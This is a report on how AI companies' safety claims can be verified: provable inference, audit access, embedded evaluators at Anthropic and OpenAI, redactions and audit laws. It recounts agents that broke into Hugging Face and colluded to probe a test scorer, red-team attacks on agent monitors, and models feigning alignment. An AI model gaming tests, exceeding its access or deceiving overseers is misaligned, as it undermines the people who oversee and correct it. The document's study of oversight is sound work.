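In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that uses *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a fingerprint of the model's weights that it cannot later change unnoticed. It then attaches a proof to an answer, and anyone with the fingerprint, the question and the answer can check that the committed model produced the answer, without seeing the weights.

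As recently as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described such proofs as thousands of times slower than running the model normally, and infeasible for large models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the prototype's overhead at about 72 times, rising to about 94 times at the heaviest load. The prototype was tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) is about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads.

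Those figures come from Anthropic's own tests, and the prototype has large limits. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that the prototype handles only one type of model and at most 1,024 tokens at a time, far less than a real conversation. The model must also use whole-number arithmetic and choose its words without randomness, which commercial services generally don't do. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 replies generated in the ordinary way matched the provable version's preferred words at every position. Anthropic has announced no plan to build FlashProve into its commercial services.

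Other methods are easier to run but require more trust. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes a compact fingerprint of a model's activations as it answers, which can expose a changed model. The checker needs its own copy of the model to compare fingerprints, so an outsider could not use the method on a secret model. Some chips can certify which software they are running, but according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, users must trust the chip's maker, and the protection against physical tampering is limited.

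Even a perfect proof would settle only one kind of claim about a developer's practices, that the model on sale is the one the auditor tested. The proof concerns the model's weights, so it would not show whether the developer had switched off a filter around the model. If the developer produces proofs for only some answers to save money, someone else has to choose those answers from a complete list.

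### When a conclusion expires

A claim that a product is safe because of a verified score can become false within a day, even though the score remains an accurate record of the test. The developer may release a new model, or keep the same model but give it a new tool, loosen a filter or send some users' questions to a cheaper version. Brundage and colleagues call this *configuration drift*. They also note that a model which refuses harmful requests in a chat may still enable harm when software links many of its actions into a long task.

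METR's review of the August risk report covered the models that Anthropic had on July 15, 2026, and METR published it 16 weeks later, on November 5. In that time, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. METR's finding of low risk could still be right about the July models, but a reader in November would need further evidence before applying it to the newer ones.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and the safeguards in place, and want the conclusion to lapse when one of them changes materially. They would check faster-changing things more often. Governance might need a deep review once or twice a year, and a new model or a serious incident would trigger its own review. Automated monitoring would track the settings of live products, which can change at any time.

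Deciding which changes are material is hard. Financial auditors have working rules for how large an error must be to matter, but nobody has agreed on how large a gain in ability should invalidate an AI audit. If every adjustment invalidated the audit, no audit would stay valid for a week. A developer that made the decision itself would have a reason to call most changes minor.

### Secrets, security and the public reader

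Developers object, with reason, that deep access could expose trade secrets or help attackers. A thief with a model's weights could run it without its safeguards, and an auditor who works for several developers might carry ideas from one to another. Anthropic considers details of its training and computing commercially sensitive.

While lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as checking its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google may be right about verifying a test score, but not about verifying a claim of completeness.

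Other industries have ways to share confidential information while limiting its spread. Before a merger, companies often let a "clean team" see confidential files on condition that its members take no part in decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict. An AI developer could likewise limit access to two or three named auditors under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or divide the material so that no single auditor sees all of it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises or on monitored devices.

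Sealed computing environments can protect the auditor's secrets as well as the developer's. If a developer saw an auditor's test questions, it could train its model on the answers. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but so far only with small models that were not in commercial use.

Using restricted teams makes an audit safer but also weaker. Colleagues who cannot see the evidence cannot catch the team's mistakes, and auditors who each see only one part may all miss a problem that shows up only when the parts are examined together. A lead auditor who can see everyone's findings reduces that risk, but the developer then has to trust at least one outsider with nearly everything.

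Public readers can check less than the auditor can, because the conclusion is published but much of the evidence is not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that publishing exactly what was speeding up the research could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

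People can rely on an audit of company accounts without seeing the invoices because accountants broadly agree on how to examine them. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there is no such agreement on how to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, so an auditor has to rely on judgement that outsiders cannot inspect.

METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. Brundage and colleagues also propose giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. But if two auditors read the same secret evidence and disagreed, the public would have little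 basis for judging which had reasoned better.

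## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Outsiders first tested frontier models in small, informal projects. In March 2023 the Alignment Research Center team that later became METR published tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the team's caveat that it would still need to test the final version of GPT-4 and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the model's dangerous capabilities. METR later added that it had no formal arrangement with any developer that guaranteed access. By 2025 outside testers had more access. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI stated that it gave them early checkpoints (copies saved during training) of its model o3, as well as the final release candidates.

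The UK and US government institutes test models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US institute found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then they combined them with a way of misleading the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. They had studied the system before release, but they carried out the attack on the released product. In 2026 METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before release, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that included earlier checkpoints. Such work needs the developer's cooperation. The only evaluations METR lists without company involvement are of Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families.

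### From the model to the company

Developers use new models internally before the public gets them. METR argued in January 2025 that a model can already be dangerous at that stage, so testing before release is not enough. In 2026 it also began to examine the safeguards on internal use. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and METR published the results in March. In October it published a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research. Both exercises found vulnerabilities new to the field or the company. Testing the model alone would not have revealed them, because they were in the monitoring software.

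Outside evaluators can also come in to investigate an incident. In July 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR set out the questions an outside investigation of such an event should answer, the access it might need and how investigators should share their findings. On August 26 it published what it called a "brief independent investigation" of the break-in. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which the test should have kept apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the test's scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers.

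Hugging Face could study the intrusion into its own systems, but only OpenAI had the record of what the agents wrote to one another. With access to that record, METR could say something about why the attack happened as well as how. But a brief study of one incident cannot show how common such incidents are, which is now disputed. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and alleged that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". To check that number, an investigator would need OpenAI's full list of incidents and a way to tell whether it was complete.

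### Anthropic's three tiers

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access to its systems similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. The two sides had bargained hard over the terms. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. The day before the announcement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more flexible.

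Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, though Anthropic says it will consider giving the group more access and freer publication after its current review. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. The third tier, which includes only METR, adds access like an employee's. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and has begun talks with Hugging Face.

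The METR team has company laptops, office space and internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

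In the same announcement, Anthropic listed four things an evaluator needs: expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access and freedom to publish. SecureBio does not yet have the freedom to publish. The expertise includes being able to tell when an evaluation has failed, for instance because the model only pretended to share its developer's aims.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs responds that large banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow procedures that took decades to develop. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and he wants the number of evaluators to grow with the models' capabilities.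 John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people have asked for. Both can be right, since six people can investigate a few questions well but cannot vouch for the whole company. Bank examiners also work for a regulator that the bank cannot dismiss, whereas Anthropic chose METR.

### METR's study of AI research at Anthropic

METR's report of November 5, 2026, shows how much an evaluator can learn inside a company and how much of that may stay confidential. From August 12 to October 29, METR tried to establish whether Anthropic's research progress had accelerated, how much of the acceleration came from AI, and whether anything would soon slow it down. The project began well before the October arrangement and ran under different terms.

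thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the evidence. It included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and the efficiency of training, internal surveys, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews with key staff. Two Anthropic researchers met METR often, gathered data and did some of the analysis. METR believed that nobody at the company knew more about measuring the acceleration, so their help made the study better informed. It also made METR dependent on employees of the company it was studying. Anthropic kept particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews and, in a few cases, withheld relevant information.

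The main measurement used an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic had recently published a lower figure, 1.7, in the system card for its model Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these were unreleased and had finished training between July and October, so nobody outside the company could have made the same calculation.

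METR's overall estimate was less precise than the index. METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The range is wider to allow for doubts about the index itself. Its benchmarks favour tasks with easily checked answers, which could exaggerate progress, and Anthropic's models may have improved unusually slowly in the earlier period. But some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index had sometimes understated improvements in real use.

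METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If the causes simply add up, AI accounts for 80% of the increase from the old pace to the doubled one, so without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace.

Staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. A simple calculation shows how large the gap can be. If AI makes half of the work on a project 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the project takes

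1/2 + (1/2 × 1/12) ≈ 0.54

of its former time. It goes about 1.85 times as fast, because the unchanged half sets the limit.

METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in that finding because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Team members also disagreed with one another. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening, most of the METR staff on the project shared the estimate of a doubled pace.

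### What the redactions removed

Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information from the November report. METR could publish its general conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and say whether its findings depended on that material. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence in METR's full report of about 100 pages. It also removed the detailed description of the data METR had seen, so the public version only summarizes that data.

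Readers can examine the index and the estimate of 1.9, and compare the estimate with what they know of released models. They can do much less to check the finding about bottlenecks, because Anthropic removed the analysis behind it, even though that finding is more relevant to predicting how fast AI will progress next year. thezvi suggests that Congress should subpoena the company for the full report, which would let at least some people outside Anthropic and METR weigh the evidence.

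The October terms appear to let Anthropic redact less. They limit redactions to narrow categories, while the stated purpose of the November redactions was to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. Much of METR's data on training and computing power could help other developers without being customer data, legally privileged or a detail of model architecture. But CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says the permitted redactions cover areas "such as" those three, so the full list may be longer. METR's first report under the October terms will be better evidence of how narrow the categories are.

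### OpenAI's pilot

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic had already promised to do. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups for a first phase. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the terms that OpenAI and Apollo published.

Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developer's intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run. It and OpenAI have not yet agreed on the scope of a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

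Goodfire, by contrast, will analyse the inner workings of models to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings. thezvi thinks this resembles contract work, and that description fits better than "independent assessment". Such help can teach a company a lot, but it gives the public less evidence about whether the company's claims are true.

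UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) add details about Apollo's contact with staff. The two companies' terms compare as follows.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | The OpenAI pilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Agreed questions about alignment and safeguards during training and internal use |
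| Duration | Under way by October 15, 2026 | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 |
| Staff | Six | Six from Apollo |
| Access | Internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk teams; no customer data, privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, data and records, depending on the assessment; no internal Slack messages |
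| Contact with employees | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk | Apollo: employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can propose others |
| Publication | No approval needed; redactions in narrow categories, which METR can criticise publicly | Apollo: two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce: no public results on internal-only models |

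OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo before an assessment on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Afterwards, it may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from a report, including evidence for a conclusion. OpenAI can't use either power to suppress a conclusion just because it dislikes it. But most of what happens inside an AI company counts as confidential, so Apollo might publish an unfavourable conclusion with little of the evidence that would persuade a sceptical reader.

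### Attestation

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls *attestation*, or if Apollo can establish it in some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

If an OpenAI researcher tells Apollo that colleagues ignored a warning from a monitoring system, Apollo can look for the warning in the records it has permission to see. If it finds the warning and can show that nobody responded, it can report the lapse, subject to redaction. If it finds nothing, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. OpenAI might confirm the story, correct it if the researcher was mistaken, or decline. If it declined, readers would learn that OpenAI refused to confirm something, but not necessarily what.

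The rule has a reasonable purpose. People misremember, repeat rumours and misunderstand projects they don't work on, so an evaluator that printed every remark would publish mistakes. A formal confirmation also makes it hard for the company to deny the fact later. But conversations are most valuable when they reveal something the records leave out, and Apollo needs the company's agreement to report that information.

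Readers can learn less from a refusal if OpenAI often refuses harmless requests. Suppose half of the statements Apollo wants to confirm would embarrass the company. If OpenAI declines to confirm 60% of the embarrassing statements and 10% of the harmless ones, the chance that a refused statement is embarrassing is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or 86%. If it instead declines half of the harmless ones, citing confidentiality, the chance falls to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5), or 55%. Frequent refusals would therefore protect the company by making each one less informative. Apollo could partly counter this by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many it received.

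An evaluator's right to describe its own limits works similarly. METR has said its reports will openly describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work, and Apollo will list the questions it could not assess. A reader who knows that an evaluator saw one training run will not take its findings as a judgment of the whole company. But some limits are hard to describe. METR notes that it could not clearly explain certain redactions in the November report without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

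### Whether the pilot meets Altman's pledge

Critics of the pilot compare it with Altman's September promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in an NPR article that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. She values such contact because employees tell evaluators what the evaluators have missed. If an employee without approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

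Another complaint is the pilot's narrow scope. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR proposed a broader survey of misalignment than the pilot allows. METR also asked to analyse internal incidents, giving Hugging Face as an example. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi considers an evaluator's main job.

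OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, says OpenAI is giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Evaluators can also ask to speak to employees not yet approved. OpenAI presents the pilot as part of its commitments under the White House accord, which asks for less than Altman promised. Apollo calls the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

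The critics have the better case on the wording of the pledge. OpenAI itself offers only "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", and evaluators who need permission to talk to most employees do not have an employee's access. The best defence of the pilot is that it is only the first phase. If so, the follow-up assessments should show improvements. One is already planned for Transluce's follow-up, as OpenAI intends to share how test results affect its decisions to release models. The pilot also has an advantage over Anthropic's top tier, which contains a single evaluator, because four groups with different skills are less likely to all miss the same problem. However, they can correct one another only where their subjects overlap.

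### The three dismissed researchers

Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed also regard the pilot as a retreat from Altman's pledge. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation. They argue that the pilot's structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, writes that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they had to when Altman had already made a public commitment.

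OpenAI and two of the researchers disagree about whether the company dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in confidentiality, because an employee who goes outside the agreed channels could expose customers' data or details that help attackers. The researchers know from the inside how OpenAI treats evaluators, but they also have a grievance against it. The answer depends on what they shared and which rules applied at the time, and none of the four assessments covers that.

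The dismissals can affect the evaluators' work even if they were justified, because an employee who is unsure of the rules has good reason to stay silent. Clear permission would help. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR and has told them which subjects to avoid, so they can judge for themselves whether a conversation is safe. OpenAI's list of approved employees gives similar certainty to the people on it, but leaves out anyone OpenAI overlooked or preferred not to include.

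### How far inside access settles the four kinds of claim

An office and a laptop help an evaluator least with checking test results, because that work mainly requires access to the model. Anthropic supplied the benchmark scores in METR's November report, along with sample tasks and answers that METR could inspect, so the estimate of 1.9 depends on Anthropic having recorded the scores correctly. Apollo will receive models and computing power for its own tests, so it could check a score by reproducing it.

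Inside access has already exposed an omission in Anthropic's August risk report. METR read the private version and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic wrote both versions, so comparing them could not show whether the private one was complete. Transluce may find gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, but failing to run a test is a different problem from running it and leaving it out of a report.

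The most direct evidence so far about the companies' claims on their practices comes from the three-week attacks on their monitoring systems. A company can truthfully say that it monitors its agents even if the monitor misses things, and the attacks showed that both companies' monitors did. METR's team at Anthropic can also examine whether staff follow the company's rules, a task that no group yet has at OpenAI.

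Overall judgements remain the hardest to settle. After reading the November report, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had probably already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research, and promised a separate analysis of where the company stood against its policy. METR's staff disagreed with each other even after 11 weeks with the evidence. Better access had given them more evidence, but each of them still had to decide how to weigh it. A second team with the same access could show how much the answer depends on who is judging.

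## Standards for auditors and laws requiring audits

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own outside evaluators and negotiated the terms with them privately. In fields where people routinely rely on audits, a company has less say, because an audit gets its authority from a chain of institutions:

- a *standard* sets out what the company must achieve and how an auditor should check it;
- a higher body *accredits* or *licenses* auditors who have shown that they are competent and independent;
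- the auditor carries out the *audit*;
- an official body *inspects* some of the auditor's work;
- a company or auditor that breaks the rules faces a *sanction*.

A licence is stricter than accreditation because nobody may do the work without one. To join a register, a firm may only need to supply its details and pay a fee.

When a listed American company is audited, accounting rules determine what its accounts must show, and auditing standards specify what evidence the auditor must collect. States license the accountants, and their firm must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal. The PCAOB inspects the firm's work and can fine it or bar it from auditing listed companies.

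Brundage and colleagues propose a similar system for AI. It would have an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialities, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

AI also lacks an agreed safety standard, a statement of how much risk is acceptable. An auditing standard can specify how evaluators should run and report a test, but without a safety standard they usually have to judge a developer by the developer's own framework.

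### How often inspectors find bad audits

The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's audits and read the working papers. In the most serious type of deficiency, the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. Inspectors found such deficiencies in 40% of the audits they reviewed in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The rate for the four largest firms was 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024.

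These figures probably overstate how common bad audits are, because inspectors mostly choose audits they consider risky. For example, if a fifth of all audits were high-risk, and 60% of those and 15% of the rest were deficient, the true deficiency rate would be 24%. Inspectors who took 80% of their sample from the high-risk group would find deficiencies in 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 15%, or 51%, of the audits they inspected. A deficiency means that the auditor had not done enough work to know whether the company's accounts were right, not that the accounts were wrong.

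Even so, many of the firms signed opinions they could not support, despite having licensed staff and detailed standards and knowing that inspectors might read their files. Without the inspections, nobody would know how many did this. No equivalent body inspects AI evaluators' files, so their error rate is unknown.

Inspections of auditors can also fail. In 2015 KPMG, one of the four largest firms, hired a former PCAOB employee and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Its staff reviewed some of those audits again before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle federal charges over this and over staff cheating on exams. Inspectors who check only a sample of audits have to keep the sample secret, which is harder when people move between the inspecting body and the firms.

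People in AI policy already change employers often. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on how to implement California's AI safety law, lists its contributors' later employers, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives AI incident reports. An AI "auditor of auditors" would have to recruit from the same small group of people.

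### The PIP breast implants

In Europe, private certifiers called notified bodies check many medical devices before companies can sell them. National authorities designate the notified bodies, and the manufacturer chooses one and pays it. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland to certify its silicone breast implants.

PIP secretly filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its documents. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 but always announced its visits, so PIP could hide the industrial silicone. The French medicines agency discovered the fraud in 2010, when it inspected the factory after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptured implants. By then hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants. A French court convicted the company's founder,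 Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

TÜV Rheinland, an officially designated certifier under a European directive, audited PIP regularly. It examined PIP's quality system and design documents but did not test the implants or read the business records. A German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that invoices and delivery notes would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the directive did not generally require notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to act only if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. In 2021 a Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

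PIP's choice of certifier points to a weakness in accreditation. Manufacturers could apply to any notified body in the European Union, so those that most needed scrutiny could choose the most lenient one. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a dangerous artificial hip and found a notified body willing to approve it.

The EU has since strengthened the rules. A 2017 regulation requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years, and teams from several countries now help assess the notified bodies.

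An AI auditor who reads only a developer's written procedures could make the same mistake as TÜV Rheinland. The documents may describe a monitoring system that staff have switched off. To check that it is on, the auditor needs to inspect the system itself, preferably without warning.

### Checking whether a company follows its own rules

AI developers have published safety frameworks, and an outside reviewer can check whether their practices match what they claim. For instance, if a framework requires certain filters before a model with CB-1 capabilities goes on sale, the reviewer can compare the release date with the date staff turned the filters on. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) examines how such reviews might work.

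Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to make companies more likely to follow their frameworks and to reassure people inside and outside the company. They also see costs, including money, security risks and damage to a company's reputation, which practices from other industries could partly reduce. They ask:

- who should do the review, and when;
- what information the reviewer should use, and how to assess compliance;
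- what to publish, and how the findings should affect development and release.

For each of these questions they suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach.

The main limit of a compliance review is that the company being reviewed wrote the rules. In a hypothetical example, a developer that promises to fix every critical security flaw within seven days and takes ten fails its review, while one that promises to fix flaws "promptly" and takes sixty days can argue that it passed. If failure carries a fine, lawyers at both companies will recommend vaguer promises.

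California's main AI safety law gives large developers an incentive to set lenient standards for themselves. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it, and the developer can face a penalty if it does not. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds and the use of outside assessors, but the developer decides how strict to be on each.

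A developer can also rewrite its framework. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but no outsider has to agree with the justification. A reviewer who used the wrong version, such as one with an outdated wording of Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold, could reach the wrong verdict. Reviewers could avoid this by judging each decision against the framework in force at the time. They could also report which promises the company had weakened since the last review.

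A reviewer could also comment on whether the framework is strict enough. The reviewer would then be making an overall judgement about risk rather than checking practices, and two competent reviewers might disagree. The alternative is for someone other than the developer to set a minimum standard for the framework.

### Standards that evaluators propose for themselves

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association whose members include METR and Transluce, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum terms for an evaluator's independence, access and disclosures. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter that also calls for standards for independent evaluators. The signatories want developers to rely on evaluators who have full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. Jefferson Public Radio reports that they included a former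 OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

A shared standard strengthens an evaluator's position in negotiations. If one group refuses to let a developer edit its findings, the developer can look for another that allows it, unless every credible group refuses. But evaluators can enforce such terms only by refusing to test a model, which would leave it with less outside testing before release. SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra despite getting far less time than such a standard recommends.

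Evaluators also have a stake in what the standards say. They know better than most legislators what a good test requires, but they might write standards that suit their own methods and exclude newcomers. These voluntary standards could also gain legal force. A California law, published in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), will require registered auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist.

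### What the laws require

California came close to requiring audits twice. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required outside safety audits of the largest developers. SB 53 originally would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but its supporters dropped the requirement in response to opposition, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

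Illinois then became the first state to mandate independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Other laws, a federal bill and a voluntary accord take different approaches.

| Rule | Who has to comply | What the check covers | Who checks | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model; the main duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Whether the developer publishes and follows a framework, reports serious incidents and avoids misleading statements about risk | The attorney general can sue; no outside audit | In force since January 2026 |
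| California SB 813 | Auditors that want the state to designate them as independent verification organisations | Expertise, methods and independence | The state's Government Operations Agency | Law; criteria due by January 1, 2028, or by May 1, 2027 under a later order |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who audits an AI company's controls for compliance with state law | Registration, independence and the content of audit reports | The same agency, and the accountancy board for accountants | Registration compulsory from January 1, 2029 |
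| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Compliance, every year | An independent third party | Signed July 6, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Published framework and incident reports | State officials; no outside audit | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Model testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | The European Commission, which can appoint independent experts | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
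| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Ways of meeting the AI Act's duties, including outside testing | Qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions | Voluntary; published July 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers | Whether safety frameworks keep catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds | Licensed independent verification organisations | Bill in Congress |
| White House accord | Six technology companies | Internal controls | An external auditor and a board committee | Voluntary; signed September 29, 2026 |

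Here, "operations" are the individual calculations a computer performs during training. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the start date of New York's law. The Associated Press described the White House agreement in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

Illinois requires a version of the compliance review. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and structure of the laws in California and New York. The law requires developers to write their own frameworks, so an auditor could confirm that a company complied with a weak one. It does specify the subjects a framework must cover, which include cybersecurity, outside evaluations and the risks of using models internally, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

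California regulates auditors without requiring developers to hire them. No developer has to engage a verification organisation to operate in the state, according to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). SB 53 requires large developers to report how much third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but a developer that used none could apparently comply by disclosing that.

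SB 813 gives developers a modest reason to volunteer for audits. If someone sues a developer over harm from a model, an audit that met a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case. A verification organisation may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the result, but it could still lose the client after a harsh report.

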